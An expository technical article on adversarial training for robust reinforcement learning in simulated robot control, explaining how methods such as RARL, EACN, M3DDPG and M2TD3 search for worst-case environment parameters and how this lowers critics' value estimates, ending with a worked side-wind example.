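# Adversarial environment perturbation in reinforcement learning: effects on value estimates and robustness

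## Critics, value estimates and perturbed environments

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. When the agent will control a robot, engineers usually train it in a physics simulator first, because learning on the real machine is slow and a bad fall can break it. No simulator matches the machine exactly. The real torso may be heavier than the simulated one, or the floor more slippery, so an agent that performed well in simulation can fail on the real robot. One remedy is adversarial training, in which a second procedure, the adversary, searches within some limit for the settings or disturbances that reduce the agent's reward most, and the agent learns under them.

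Many agents also learn to predict future reward, and these predictions fall when the adversary's search feeds into that learning. Part of the drop is the caution the designer intended, part comes from an adversary that can change the environment more freely than nature does, and part is error.

### Rewards, returns and values

At each time step, the agent observes a state s, takes an action a and receives a numerical reward r, and the environment then moves to a next state s′. In Hopper, a standard test task in which a simulated one-legged robot must hop forward, the state is a list of 11 positions and velocities, and the action is a set of three joint torques. The transition function, or dynamics, maps a state and an action to a next state or to probabilities over next states. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from states.

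The return is the sum of all rewards from the present step on, with later rewards counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and an agent that earned 1 per step forever would have a return of 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Small losses also add up, so a disturbance that lowers the reward by 0.1 at every step lowers that return by 10.

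The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. It depends on both the policy and the environment, so strapping a weight to a robot's back can change the value even if the policy, state and action stay the same.

### The actor-critic loop

*Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning* (Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues, 2015) describes deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the training loop on which many robust methods build. DDPG has two neural networks: an actor, μ, which maps a state to an action, and a critic, Q, which predicts the value of a state-action pair.

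The agent acts with the actor's choice plus some random noise, for exploration, and stores each step as a record (s, a, r, s′) in a replay buffer, a large memory that discards its oldest entries when full. At every step the algorithm also draws a random batch of old records. Random drawing matters because successive steps of one episode resemble each other too closely to be good training data. For each record the algorithm computes a target, the number that the critic should have predicted:

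y = r + γQ(s′, μ(s′))

The target y is the reward the agent received plus the discounted value the critic predicts for the next state. The algorithm adjusts the critic to shrink the squared gap between Q(s, a) and y, then adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates higher. Because the critic helps to compute its own target, training can diverge, so DDPG computes y with slowly updated copies of the actor and critic, called target networks. *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025) still starts from the same actor, critic and target networks.

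Errors in the target accumulate in this loop. If something lowers every target by a constant δ, the critic settles δ/(1 − γ) too low, which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. The actor responds only to differences between actions, however, so subtracting the same constant from every prediction does not change its update. Underestimation is harmful when the critic is too low for some actions and not for others.

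The target also depends on the environment that produced the record. For a deterministic policy, the expectation in the value equation depends only on the environment, so Lillicrap and colleagues can train the critic on old records that a different policy generated. If the environment changes, the same equation describes a different value.

Lillicrap and colleagues tested such critics without an adversary, comparing the values predicted after training with the returns the policies earned in test episodes. The predictions agreed with the returns without systematic bias on simple tasks and were worse on harder ones, though the policies for the harder tasks were often still good.

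### What an adversary can change

The nominal environment is the reference environment with its default settings. A perturbed environment differs from it in some environment parameter ω. The adversary can choose ω from the perturbation range Ω, which theorists call the uncertainty set. Often a single number, the radius, limits how far ω may lie from the nominal setting.

The simplest perturbation changes a physical parameter, such as a mass or a friction coefficient. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of six simulated robot tasks, supplies ranges for one, two or three parameters at a time. In one task, where a humanoid has to stand up, the torso mass runs from 0.1 to 16.0. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) instead lets an adversary apply forces to the foot of a hopper or to both feet of a two-legged walker. Other methods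 let the adversary change the agent's actions. In the most general formulation, the adversary sees the current state and action and picks the probabilities of the next state from an allowed set.

Attacks on the agent's observations falsify what the agent sees without changing the physics, and Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues treat them as a separate problem.

The distinction between perturbing forces and perturbing parameters is not sharp. Pinto and colleagues argue that extra friction is equivalent to an extra force at the point of contact, against the direction of motion, so training against forces should carry over to changed masses and surfaces. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes reports that it does. However, a robot's mass normally stays the same for a whole episode, while a push can change at every step.

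Once there is a range of environments, the designer has to decide what counts as doing well across it. Write J(π, ω) for the expected return of policy π in environment ω. The robust objective is

max over π of [ min over ω in Ω of J(π, ω) ]

which asks for the policy whose worst environment is least bad. Domain randomization, the common alternative, has no adversary. It draws ω at random from the range, typically with equal probability everywhere, and optimizes the mean:

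max over π of [ average over ω in Ω of J(π, ω) ]

Average and worst-case returns can rank policies differently. In a hypothetical example, one policy earns 100 in two environments and 10 in a third, while another earns 60 in all three. The first has the higher average, 70 to 60, but the lower worst case, 10 to 60. Pinto and colleagues object to the average because it assumes a known distribution over environments, and because many policies that score well on it are likely to fail in environments unlike those used in training. This objection is strong when the probability of each environment is unknown. When the designer knows the probabilities and one failure in three is acceptable, it is sensible to maximize the average, as domain randomization does with a convincing record in applications.

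### How the idea developed

The max-min objective is older than deep learning. *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities* (Satia and Lave, 1973) treated sequential decisions under unknown transition probabilities as a game, with a pessimistic max-min version and an optimistic max-max version.

In H∞ control, a theory of robust control developed in the late twentieth century, engineers treat the gap between the model and the real machine as an external disturbance. Random noise represents this gap poorly because a modeling error, such as a wrong mass, pushes the system off course in a consistent way. The theory therefore limits how strongly any disturbance can affect the system's error. Finding such a controller amounts to solving a game between the best control and the worst disturbance.

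Morimoto and Doya (2005), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, applied this game to learning agents. They added a "disturber" to the actor and critic, which learns the worst push while the actor learns the best response. The reward includes a term that grows with the square of the disturbance. Because the disturber works against the actor, this term discourages large pushes and replaces the hard limit used elsewhere. In the conference version of the paper, Morimoto and Doya trained an ordinary controller and a robust one to swing up a simulated pendulum of 1 kg with a friction coefficient of 0.01. The ordinary controller needed fewer swings, but when the pendulum's mass was 3 kg and the friction coefficient 0.3, it failed while the robust controller still succeeded.

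In the same year two papers in operations research gave the max-min problem its standard theory, the robust Markov decision process. (A Markov decision process is the formal model of states, actions, rewards and transitions described above.) Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, started from a statistical worry: people estimate transition probabilities from limited data, and the best policy can be very sensitive to the errors. Their remedy attaches a set of plausible probabilities to each state and action and puts a minimum inside the value equation:

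V(s) = max over a of [ min over p of E(r + γV(s′)) ]

Here p ranges over the plausible probabilities for that state and action, and E is the expectation under p. If these sets of probabilities are well chosen, the extra computation is small, at least when there are few enough states to list.

Pinto and colleagues extended adversarial training to tasks whose states can't be listed, by making the adversary a second reinforcement learning agent that earns whatever the first one loses. On four of their five simulated tasks, with 50 training runs on each, the resulting policies earned more on average than those of a standard algorithm even with no disturbance present. On the pendulum, by contrast, robustness reduced speed somewhat under nominal conditions, so the effect of robustness on nominal performance varies. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes both Pinto's method and domain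 randomization in a library of 17 robust algorithms. Over 273 perturbation settings, the robust methods beat the standard ones on average, though both groups got markedly worse as the perturbations grew.

### Low compared with what?

If the critic of an adversarially trained agent predicts a return of 650, whether that estimate is too low depends on which return it should match. The same policy has at least three candidate returns.

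The nominal value is the return the policy gets in the nominal environment. The fixed worst case is the lowest return it gets when one ω from the range applies for the whole episode. The per-step worst case is the lowest return it gets when the adversary may choose a new ω at every time step. This last value also depends on what the adversary knows when it chooses, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) distinguishes models on that basis. Work in deep reinforcement learning usually assumes that the adversary sees at least the current state.

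The three values always come in the same order:

nominal value ≥ fixed worst case ≥ per-step worst case

The first inequality holds because Ω includes the nominal environment, so the minimum over Ω cannot exceed the nominal value. The second holds because an adversary that may change ω at every step may also keep it fixed, so its minimum cannot exceed the fixed adversary's. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, state the second result for optimal policies, using costs instead of rewards, so their inequality is reversed.

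They also explain why the lowest of the three values appears so often in practice. The fixed problem fits their statistics better but seems hard to solve, while the per-step problem can be solved with a step-by-step recursion. So they solve the per-step problem and use its value as a bound on the value of the fixed one.

Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, the report version of the 2005 article, proves that the bound is exact for any stationary policy, meaning one that applies the same rule at every step, if the uncertainty set is rectangular. In a rectangular set, the adversary's choice for one state and action places no restriction on its choice for any other, and the per-step and fixed worst cases are then equal. A robot's mass doesn't meet this condition, because a torso that weighs 10 kg when the robot pushes off also weighs 10 kg when it lands. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues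 describe the parameter ranges of their benchmark as non-rectangular, and there the per-step value can be strictly lower than the fixed one, by an amount that varies from task to task.

A critic can estimate any of the three values, depending on how its target is built. With records from the nominal environment and the plain formula for y, it estimates the nominal value. *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification* (Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2022) gives the critic ω as an extra input and uses the same ω in the critic's estimate and in its target, y = r + γQ(s′, μ(s′), ω), so the critic learns a separate value for each fixed environment. If the target instead takes a new minimum over ω at each step, as the robust value equation does, the critic estimates the per-step worst case.

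Suppose, again with invented figures, that the policy with the predicted value of 650 has a nominal value of 1,000, a fixed worst case of 800 and a per-step worst case of 650. If the critic was built for the per-step problem, its prediction is exactly right. The prediction is also 150 below the fixed worst case and 350 below the nominal value, but neither gap is a learning error. If the critic had predicted 600, the 50-point shortfall from the per-step worst case would be underestimation bias, which means predicting less than the return the policy gets in the environment the prediction is meant to describe.

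What the prediction should describe depends on the intended use. Tanabe and colleagues, for example, consider a single controller for mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly from one another, where each arm keeps its own ω throughout an episode. For this use, the fixed worst case is the right comparison, and a perfect estimate of the per-step value is too pessimistic by 150.

These reference values are harder to measure than to define. Measuring the nominal value only requires running the policy and adding up the rewards, discounted as the critic discounts them. Measuring the fixed worst case requires a search, usually over a grid of test environments, and a coarse grid can miss the true minimum. Measuring the per-step value requires finding the strongest possible adversary. If either search falls short of the worst case, the resulting estimate is too high, and an accurate critic will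 appear to underestimate the value.

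## How the worst case is searched for during training

For most simulated robots, no formula gives the worst ω in the range, because the worst ω depends on how a neural network policy behaves over hundreds of steps of contact and friction, and it changes whenever the policy does. Training algorithms therefore search for the minimum in the robust objective while the policy is learning, and the search often doesn't reach the true minimum.

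An actor-critic algorithm can search for the worst case at three points. An adversary can act while the agent collects experience, so the data already come from a harder environment. When computing the critic's target, the algorithm can search for the ω that gives the lowest predicted future return. When updating the actor, it can adjust the actor to raise the critic's prediction and ω to lower it. The choice of point determines which return the critic learns to predict and how the search can fail.

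### An adversary that collects the data

Pinto and colleagues put the adversary into the collection of experience. Their algorithm, RARL (the initials of the paper's title), trains two policies: μ controls the robot and ν pushes it. At every time step both policies see the same state s. The agent draws an action a¹ from μ(s), the adversary draws a force a² from ν(s), and the simulator applies them together:

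s′ = P(s, a¹, a²)

The simulator returns one reward r. The agent gets r and the adversary gets −r, an arrangement that game theorists call a zero-sum game.

The algorithm starts with the simulator and two policies with random weights, and repeats two phases:

1. It freezes the adversary. For a set number of iterations it runs both policies in the simulator, collects a batch of trajectories and improves the agent on the records (s, a¹, r).
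2. It freezes the agent. For a set number of iterations it collects fresh trajectories with both policies and improves the adversary on the records (s, a², −r).

Training produces an agent and an adversary, but the designer deploys only the agent. Both phases use trust region policy optimization (TRPO) to improve the policy, a standard algorithm that learns only from newly collected data and limits how much a policy can change in one update.

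The adversary's perturbations lower the rewards in the agent's trajectories, so a value estimate fitted to those trajectories is lower too. Because no step of this procedure computes a minimum, the estimate describes the return against the current adversary. It stays close to the nominal value while the adversary is weak and falls as the adversary improves.

Because the adversary is itself a reinforcement learner, it can find pushes that harm the agent several steps later. Pinto and colleagues examined an adversary trained against a cart that balances a pole. When the cart stood still and the pole already leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the cart was moving fast and the pole was upright, it pushed in the direction of travel, so that the pole would fall unless the cart sped up and risked leaving the track. The agent could have countered a backward push by slowing down.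 Against a hopping robot, the adversary impeded the robot's motion in the air and, when the robot was on the ground, pushed it upward to reduce the foot's friction.

The designer has to choose where the forces act and how large they may be. *UACER* (2025), a later method that adds a group of critics to this kind of training, caps the force at 0.005 on the pole of a cart-pole task and at 1.0 on the feet of a walking robot. If the cap is too high, the method fails. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always keep the agent from doing the task.

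RARL's second phase also uses simulation time that does not directly improve the agent, and the designer has to choose how to divide the time between the phases. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* (2022) includes two common choices, one and three adversary updates per agent update, among its baselines. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) still starts from RARL's zero-sum game.

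### Why taking turns can diverge

Alternation has a weakness that more simulation time does not cure. Tanabe and colleagues show it on a function of two numbers:

f(x, y) = y² − x² + αxy

Here the agent chooses x to make f large, the adversary chooses y to make f small, and the constant α sets how strongly x and y interact. The solution is x = 0, y = 0, because neither player can gain by changing only its own variable.

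Suppose each player, on its turn, moves all the way to its best reply. With y frozen, the slope of f in x is −2x + αy, which is zero at x = (α/2)y. With x frozen, the slope in y is 2y + αx, which is zero at y = −(α/2)x. One full round therefore multiplies y by −α²/4. If α is greater than 2, this factor is larger than 1 in size, so every round takes the players further from the solution. With α = 3 and a start at y = 1, the sequence runs x = 1.5, y = −2.25, x = −3.375, y ≈ 5.06, and grows without limit. With α = 1, the procedure converges, with y going from 1 to −0.25 to 0.0625 and on toward zero.

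Small simultaneous steps avoid the problem here. With α = 3, if both players move at the same time by 0.1 times their slopes, the distance to the solution shrinks by about 15% at every step. If the multiplier is above roughly 0.31, this procedure diverges too.

The example overstates the danger for RARL in practice, because each phase stops after a fixed number of updates, usually well before reaching a best reply. Tanabe and colleagues accept that stopping early reduces the problem, but point to a second source of instability. RARL's value estimate doesn't take the adversary's behavior as input, so from the agent's perspective the environment changes whenever the adversary does, which makes learning hard.

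Experiments by Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the trouble is real, at least for the version they ran. On a walking robot with unknown floor friction, RARL earned an average return of 150 when built on DDPG and 379 with the original TRPO, while domain randomization earned 3,590. Domain randomization had a stronger base algorithm, which explains part of the gap, but the paper's gradient-based method also far outperformed RARL when both used DDPG. These figures are hard to reconcile with the good results Pinto and colleagues reported. One difference is that the adversary of Tanabe and colleagues picks a single ω regardless of the state, whereas the original adversary chooses a new force at each step in response to the robot.

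### Attacking through the critic

Training a second policy is expensive, and the agent's own critic already holds an estimate of which states are bad. Schott, Hajri and Lamprier (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use that estimate as the adversary. Their method, the environment attack based on the critic network (EACN), builds on an algorithm whose critic V(x) predicts the value of an observation x without taking an action as input. The procedure at each attacked step needs only x, the critic and a radius ε:

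1. Compute ∇V(x), the slope of the predicted value with respect to each number in the observation.
2. Compute the perturbation η = −ε∇V(x)/‖∇V(x)‖, a step of length ε in the direction in which the prediction falls fastest.
3. Form the perturbed observation x′ = x + η.
4. Move the simulator to the state that matches x′, and let the agent continue from there.

A small step of length ε against the gradient lowers the predicted value V by about ε‖∇V‖. For example, if V has slopes 3 and −4 in the two components of an observation, its gradient has length 5. With ε = 0.05, the perturbation is η = (−0.03, 0.04), and V falls by about 0.25.

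In Schott and colleagues' driving task, EACN shifts the positions and speeds of the cars around the agent's car, and in a game in which a bird has to fly through gaps, it shifts the obstacles up or down. The attack has to change the simulator's state. When they applied the same gradient only to the agent's observations, training did not improve performance in denser traffic. They attribute this to the agent seeing danger where there was none and learning to treat dangerous-looking observations as safe. An attack on the actor's network that did change the simulator's state didn't help either, because it led to unexpected but not difficult situations. With a suitable ε, EACN produced agents that matched agents trained directly in the denser traffic.

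EACN saves the most time when the designer has to tune the radius. RARL needs a newly trained adversary for each radius, which took a million simulation steps in these experiments, while EACN needs one gradient per attacked step. However, EACN searches only along a straight line from the present state, so it cannot plan a sequence of disturbances as a trained adversary can. It also depends on the critic, because if V assigns low values to the wrong states, the attack sends the agent to those states. EACN requires a simulator whose state can be set from the observation, which is simple for the positions of cars but can be difficult for a camera image.

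### A minimum inside the critic's target

M3DDPG changes the formula for the target, whereas RARL and EACN change only the data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2019) introduced M3DDPG in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Minimax Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient* for games with several learning agents, where a policy can fail as soon as its opponents change their behavior. Each agent therefore trains as if, at every step, all the others will choose the actions that are worst for it.

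Tanabe and colleagues adapt M3DDPG to a single robot by treating the environment as the only other agent, with ω as its action. The critic takes three inputs, Q(s, a, ω), and its target is

y = r + γ min over ω′ in Ω of Q(s′, μ(s′), ω′)

Neither paper can compute this minimum exactly, since Q is a neural network and ω′ is continuous. Li and colleagues considered a full gradient descent inside every update and rejected it as too expensive. They take a single step instead. In the adapted version, for a stored record (s, a, ω, r, s′), the procedure is as follows:

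1. Compute the next action μ(s′) with the target copy of the actor.
2. Take the environment's current choice, ω̂, and compute the slope g of Q(s′, μ(s′), ω̂) with respect to ω̂.
3. Set ω′ = ω̂ − βg, where β is the step size.
4. Compute y = r + γQ(s′, μ(s′), ω′) and adjust Q(s, a, ω) towards it.

Suppose, for illustration, that r = 5, γ = 0.99 and the critic predicts 800 at ω̂. If the step lowers the prediction to 780, the target falls from 797 to about 777. These drops accumulate from one target to the next. The original algorithm also uses the one-step search in the actor's update. It shifts the other agents' actions to lower the critic's prediction, then adjusts the actor to raise the prediction given those shifted actions.

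When the step size β is 0, the method reduces to ordinary training. If β is too small, the search barely perturbs anything. If it is too large, the straight-line approximation fails and the agents may learn nothing useful. Li and colleagues found that a fixed β could make training very unstable because the scale of the gradients changes as the critic learns. Dividing g by its length generally fixed this, but in some hard tasks they also had to scale the step by the size of the action. They tried β values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. *SAJA* (2025), which adapts M3DDPG to a critic that all agents share, uses 0.001.

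Even a well-chosen step finds only a nearby low point. Suppose the critic's prediction, as a function of floor friction, has one valley at 0.5 with a bottom of 700 and another at 3.5 with a bottom of 550. A search that starts at 1.0 moves toward the valley at 0.5 and misses the lower one. *ROMAX* (2021) notes that, in general, one gradient step gives only an upper bound on the true minimum. A weak search therefore leaves the target above the per-step worst case it is supposed to represent. This error partly hides the formula's pessimism, by an amount that changes as the search gets better or worse during training.

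### What the stored next state leaves out

With replayed data, a search in the target changes only the critic's input ω′, because r and s′ were recorded under the old ω. A better optimizer cannot fix this. Suppose the buffer holds a record in which a hopper with a torso mass of 3 landed in state s′. When the search tries ω′ = 1, the critic predicts the return from s′ onwards with a lighter torso. A hopper with a torso mass of 1 would have jumped differently and landed somewhere else, perhaps with a different reward, but the buffer holds only the landing that happened.

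This is valid for M3DDPG's critic because Q(s, a, ω) is the value when ω governs the present step and the adversary chooses again afterwards. Changing the torso mass from 3 to 1 for the present step means using Q(s, a, 1) instead of Q(s, a, 3), and the critic can learn Q(s, a, 1) only from records collected near a torso mass of 1. If the buffer holds few such records, the search relies on values that are mostly extrapolated.

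The problem is worse for a critic without ω as an input. Its robust target is

y = r + γ min over ω in Ω of E[Q(s′, μ(s′))], with s′ drawn from the environment ω

and the minimum now runs over the next states themselves, of which the record holds one. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the difficulty in statistical terms: a next state from the nominal environment generally gives a biased estimate of the robust target. An algorithm has to get other next states from somewhere.

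One way to find the worst case is to simulate the same step in several perturbed environments. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) let the agent act only in the nominal environment, but for the critic's update they obtain the next state from each of three perturbed simulators, for example three pole lengths in a balancing task. The target uses whichever next state has the lowest predicted value. This search cannot get stuck in a local minimum because it checks every simulator in the set, but it considers no others. Mankowitz and colleagues also tried a larger set, got similar results and settled on three to save computation. Tanabe and colleagues object that when the real range is continuous, somebody has to pick the few environments that represent it, and the choice affects the worst-case return. The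 robust agents also see more next states than an ordinary agent does, which might by itself explain their advantage, but when Mankowitz and colleagues gave the ordinary agent many more and more varied samples, it still performed poorly in comparison.

Another option moves the search back into data collection. In the method of Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2023), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, the agent takes an action, and the nominal simulator then draws N possible next states for it. The algorithm keeps one of them, with a probability proportional to

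exp(−(v(sᵢ) − v̄)/κ)

where v(sᵢ) is the predicted value of the i-th next state, v̄ is the mean prediction over all N, and κ controls how strongly the choice favors bad outcomes. With two candidates worth 100 and 90 and κ = 10, the worse state wins about 73% of the time instead of 50%. The formula follows from a limit on a statistical distance between the nominal and the perturbed environment. The buffer then holds next states that are already pessimistic, so any standard algorithm can learn from it unchanged.

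On a small grid world with a cliff, Wang and colleagues could compute the exact robust policy and compare their method with it. The best policy for the nominal environment followed the edge of the cliff, while their method learned to keep away from it, much as the exact robust policy does. The method requires N simulator calls per step. It also needs randomness, because in a deterministic simulator all N next states are identical, so Wang and colleagues add random noise to the state or the action in their control tasks. Because the choice of next state depends on the current value estimate, older records in the buffer reflect outdated estimates of which next state was worst.

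When the designer knows the robot's equations of motion, the algorithm can calculate the next state instead of using a stored one. In *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*, Lutter, Mannor and colleagues use these equations to compute the minimum in the target exactly, in continuous time. They assume that the action enters the equations linearly and that the reward splits into a part for the state and a convex cost for the action. For a disturbance of the state's rate of change with length at most ε, the worst choice is −ε∇V/‖∇V‖, the same expression as in EACN. Changes to the action or to model parameters have similar formulas. If each component of the disturbance has its own interval instead, the worst value of each component is always at an end of its interval. These formulas remove the need for a search, but only for systems with known equations of motion. Lutter and colleagues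 evaluated the method on two physical pendulum systems with extra weights attached.

### Searching in the actor's update

M2TD3, the method that Tanabe and colleagues propose, keeps ω as an input of the critic and takes the search out of the target. It builds on TD3, a successor of DDPG with twin critics, meaning two critics trained in parallel with the lower of their predictions used in the target. The algorithm keeps N guesses of the worst parameter, ω̂₁ to ω̂_N, and N is 5 in the standard version. At the start it draws them at random from Ω. Training then runs as follows:

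1. At the start of each episode, draw an ω, keep it until the episode ends, and store it with every record: (s, a, r, s′, ω).
2. At every step, draw 100 records and train both critics towards y = r + γ min(Q₁(s′, μ(s′), ω), Q₂(s′, μ(s′), ω)), with the stored ω.
3. At every second step, compute the mean of Q₁(s, μ(s), ω̂ₖ) over the states of the batch for each candidate ω̂ₖ, and select the candidate with the lowest mean.
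4. Move the actor a small step up the slope of that mean, and move the selected candidate a small step down its own slope. Leave the other candidates where they are.

In step 2 the algorithm also adds clipped random noise to the next action and to ω, so that the critic varies smoothly with both. (The pseudocode in the paper's appendix leaves out the factor γ in the target; the formula in the main text includes it.)

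Step 2 takes the minimum over two critics, not over environments. The target keeps the stored ω, so the stored next state is the correct one. The search in steps 3 and 4 needs no simulator calls, because the critic can estimate the value of any ω in the range. A bad estimate of the worst ω moves the actor in a poor direction but does not put a wrong ω into the target. The two players also update simultaneously in small steps, which prevents divergence in the y² − x² + αxy example but does not guarantee convergence when the critics are neural networks.

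The actor's objective is also an approximation, because the algorithm evaluates candidate ω̂ₖ on states from the whole buffer, including states that the robot reached under quite different parameters. The approximation would be exact if all data came from ω̂ₖ, but then the critic would have no training data from the rest of the range, and the algorithm could not use it to find the worst ω.

The sampler that draws ω for each episode balances these needs. For the first 100,000 steps it draws uniformly from Ω. After that it draws from normal distributions centered on the candidates, favoring those that the actor's update has often selected as the worst. Their spread starts at half the length of the range and narrows to a twentieth of it by the middle of training, so the data include values far from the candidates for a long time and later concentrate around them.

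### Several candidates at once

Like the one-step search of M3DDPG, a single ω̂ settles in the nearest local minimum, so the actor becomes robust around that point and possibly nowhere else. Keeping several candidates also helps because, at the best policy, two distant parameters can be equally bad, so that any change to the policy that helps with one hurts with the other. A single ω̂ then has to move back and forth between them as the policy changes, and may never settle.

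Having several candidates helps only if they stay different from one another and each has a real chance of being the worst, so the algorithm replaces some of them during training. It redraws a candidate uniformly from Ω if it lies within 0.1 of another candidate, or if its running frequency of selection drops to 5% or below. The frequencies adapt at a rate of one over the length of the last episode, so one update shifts them by 5% after an episode in which the robot fell at step 20, and by 0.1% after a full episode of 1,000 steps. Short episodes usually mean that the sampler drew a bad ω, so the algorithm should react quickly to them.

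On a simulated running robot with floor friction between 0.1 and 4.0, Tanabe and colleagues found that the friction with the lowest return changed during training, alternating among about 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0. The algorithm selected worst-case candidates near 0.1 and 4.0 early in training and near 0.5 in the middle. A search that checked only the ends of the range would have missed the worst case near 0.5, which is close to the nominal friction of 0.4.

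Tanabe and colleagues varied the number of candidates to measure how much they contribute, using the pendulum task with a pole mass between 1 and 31 and a maximum return of 1,000. They also switched off each of the two replacement rules in turn. The figures are means and standard errors over 10 training runs.

| Version of M2TD3 | Worst-case return | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 candidate | 577 ± 129 | 810 ± 90 |
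| 5 candidates (standard) | 822 ± 113 | 966 ± 25 |
| 10 candidates | 907 ± 89 | 989 ± 11 |
| 5 candidates, close ones not replaced | 907 ± 88 | 908 ± 88 |
| 5 candidates, rarely selected ones not replaced | 541 ± 145 | 690 ± 125 |

More candidates gave better policies on both measures, but without the rule that replaces rarely selected candidates, five candidates did no better than one. The rule about distance made little difference. But the uncertainties are large. Going from 5 to 10 candidates raised the worst-case return by 85, which is less than the uncertainty of the difference. The gain from 1 to 5 is only about one and a half standard errors, and the gain from 1 to 10 is about two.

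Extra candidates add little computation, since each needs only one more pass through the critic at every second step and no simulation. It is unclear how many a harder problem needs. The ablation varied a single parameter, and ten candidates cover a one-dimensional range much better than they cover the paper's three-dimensional ranges, where a friction coefficient and two masses change together.

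## Why choosing the worst case at every step lowers values further

M2TD3 uses each record's ω in the critic's target, whereas M3DDPG computes a new worst ω′ for every target. The new minimum makes the computation easier, but it also lets the adversary combine conditions that never occur together in one environment, which can push values far below the value under the worst fixed ω.

### The robust Bellman operator

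For a task with few enough states, an algorithm can store one value per state in a table V. The robust Bellman operator T turns such a table into a new one:

T V(s) = max over a of [ r + γ min over p of E_p V(s′) ]

The right-hand side is the same as in the robust value equation of Iyengar and of Nilim and El Ghaoui. For each action, T uses the allowed probabilities p that give the lowest average next-state value, E_p V(s′), then takes the highest result across actions. When there is a single known p, T is the standard Bellman operator.

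*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that T is a contraction, which means that applying it to two different tables shrinks the largest difference between their matching entries. Applying T repeatedly therefore leads to the same table from any starting table.

1. For any one action and any one p, the averages E_p V(s′) and E_p W(s′) differ by at most d, because averaging cannot enlarge the largest difference.
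2. The minima over p also differ by at most d. The p that is worst for W gives V an average no more than d higher, so the minimum for V is no more than d higher either. The same holds with V and W exchanged.
3. Multiplying by γ shrinks the difference to γd, and adding the same r to both sides changes nothing.
4. Taking the maximum over actions cannot widen the gap, for the same reason as in step 2.

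So T V and T W differ by at most γd. With γ = 0.9, two tables that start 10 apart are less than 0.1 apart after applying T 44 times. Therefore, exactly one table satisfies V = T V.

This argument holds for an uncertainty set of any shape, so applying T repeatedly always converges to a single value function, though that function may not give the worst-case return the designer intended. The proof covers only tabular value functions, so a neural network critic trained on random batches has no guarantee of converging.

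### Rectangularity

V = T V describes a fixed worst case only if the uncertainty set is rectangular, meaning the adversary can choose separately in each state. The name comes from geometry, since any allowed x in a rectangle can be paired with any allowed y.

Rectangularity makes the computation possible because it lets the adversary choose p in each state independently of its choices in other states. A policy chooses actions in the same way, which is why algorithms can improve it state by state. Finding the worst case for a given policy is then an ordinary Markov decision process, which standard algorithms can solve. The adversary's action in each state is a choice of p, and its reward is −r.

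Without rectangularity, even evaluating one given policy can be intractable. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows this with a construction adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, based on the problem of deciding whether a map of places and one-way roads has a round trip that visits every place exactly once. Each place becomes a state, and the agent has no choices. It earns 1 whenever it is at the starting place. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of leaving each place must sum to 1, and so must the probabilities of arriving there, which ties the states together. The adversary minimizes the return by keeping the agent away from the start for as long as possible. With n places, the lowest return equals 1/(1 − γⁿ) exactly when the round trip exists. Computing worst-case returns is therefore at least as hard as deciding whether the round trip exists, an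 NP-hard problem with no known polynomial-time algorithm.

The result is about uncertainty sets in general, and some sets are easy to handle. If the only unknown is one friction coefficient, a designer can run the policy at ten values and take the lowest return. The problem gets harder as the number of unknowns grows and as they constrain each other in more ways, so researchers commonly assume rectangularity. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) defines its set separately for every state and action, and *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) describes rectangularity as a common way to avoid the intractable general case.

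Assuming rectangularity makes the adversary stronger whenever the real set is not rectangular. For example, if a road has ten bends and the wind blows either from the left all day or from the right all day, the real set has two members. But both directions are possible at each bend, and T uses only this bend-by-bend information. T therefore gives the same result as it would for the smallest rectangular set that contains the real one, which has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 members, one for each way of assigning a direction to every bend.

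*Robust Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for a stationary policy, an adversary that chooses again at every step, after seeing the state, can force exactly the same lowest return as a fixed choice from this enlarged set. So an algorithm that takes a new minimum in every target in effect enlarges the range, even if the designer never changed its limits.

### Two bends in a side wind

A vehicle has to take two bends in a side wind that blows from the same direction, left or right, throughout the trip. The direct route earns 0 and then 10 in a left wind, and 10 and then 0 in a right wind. A cautious route earns 4 on each bend in either wind. The vehicle commits to a route before the first bend, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

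| Route | Left wind throughout | Right wind throughout | Fixed worst case | Per-step worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Cautious | 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 | 4 + 0.9 × 4 = 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |

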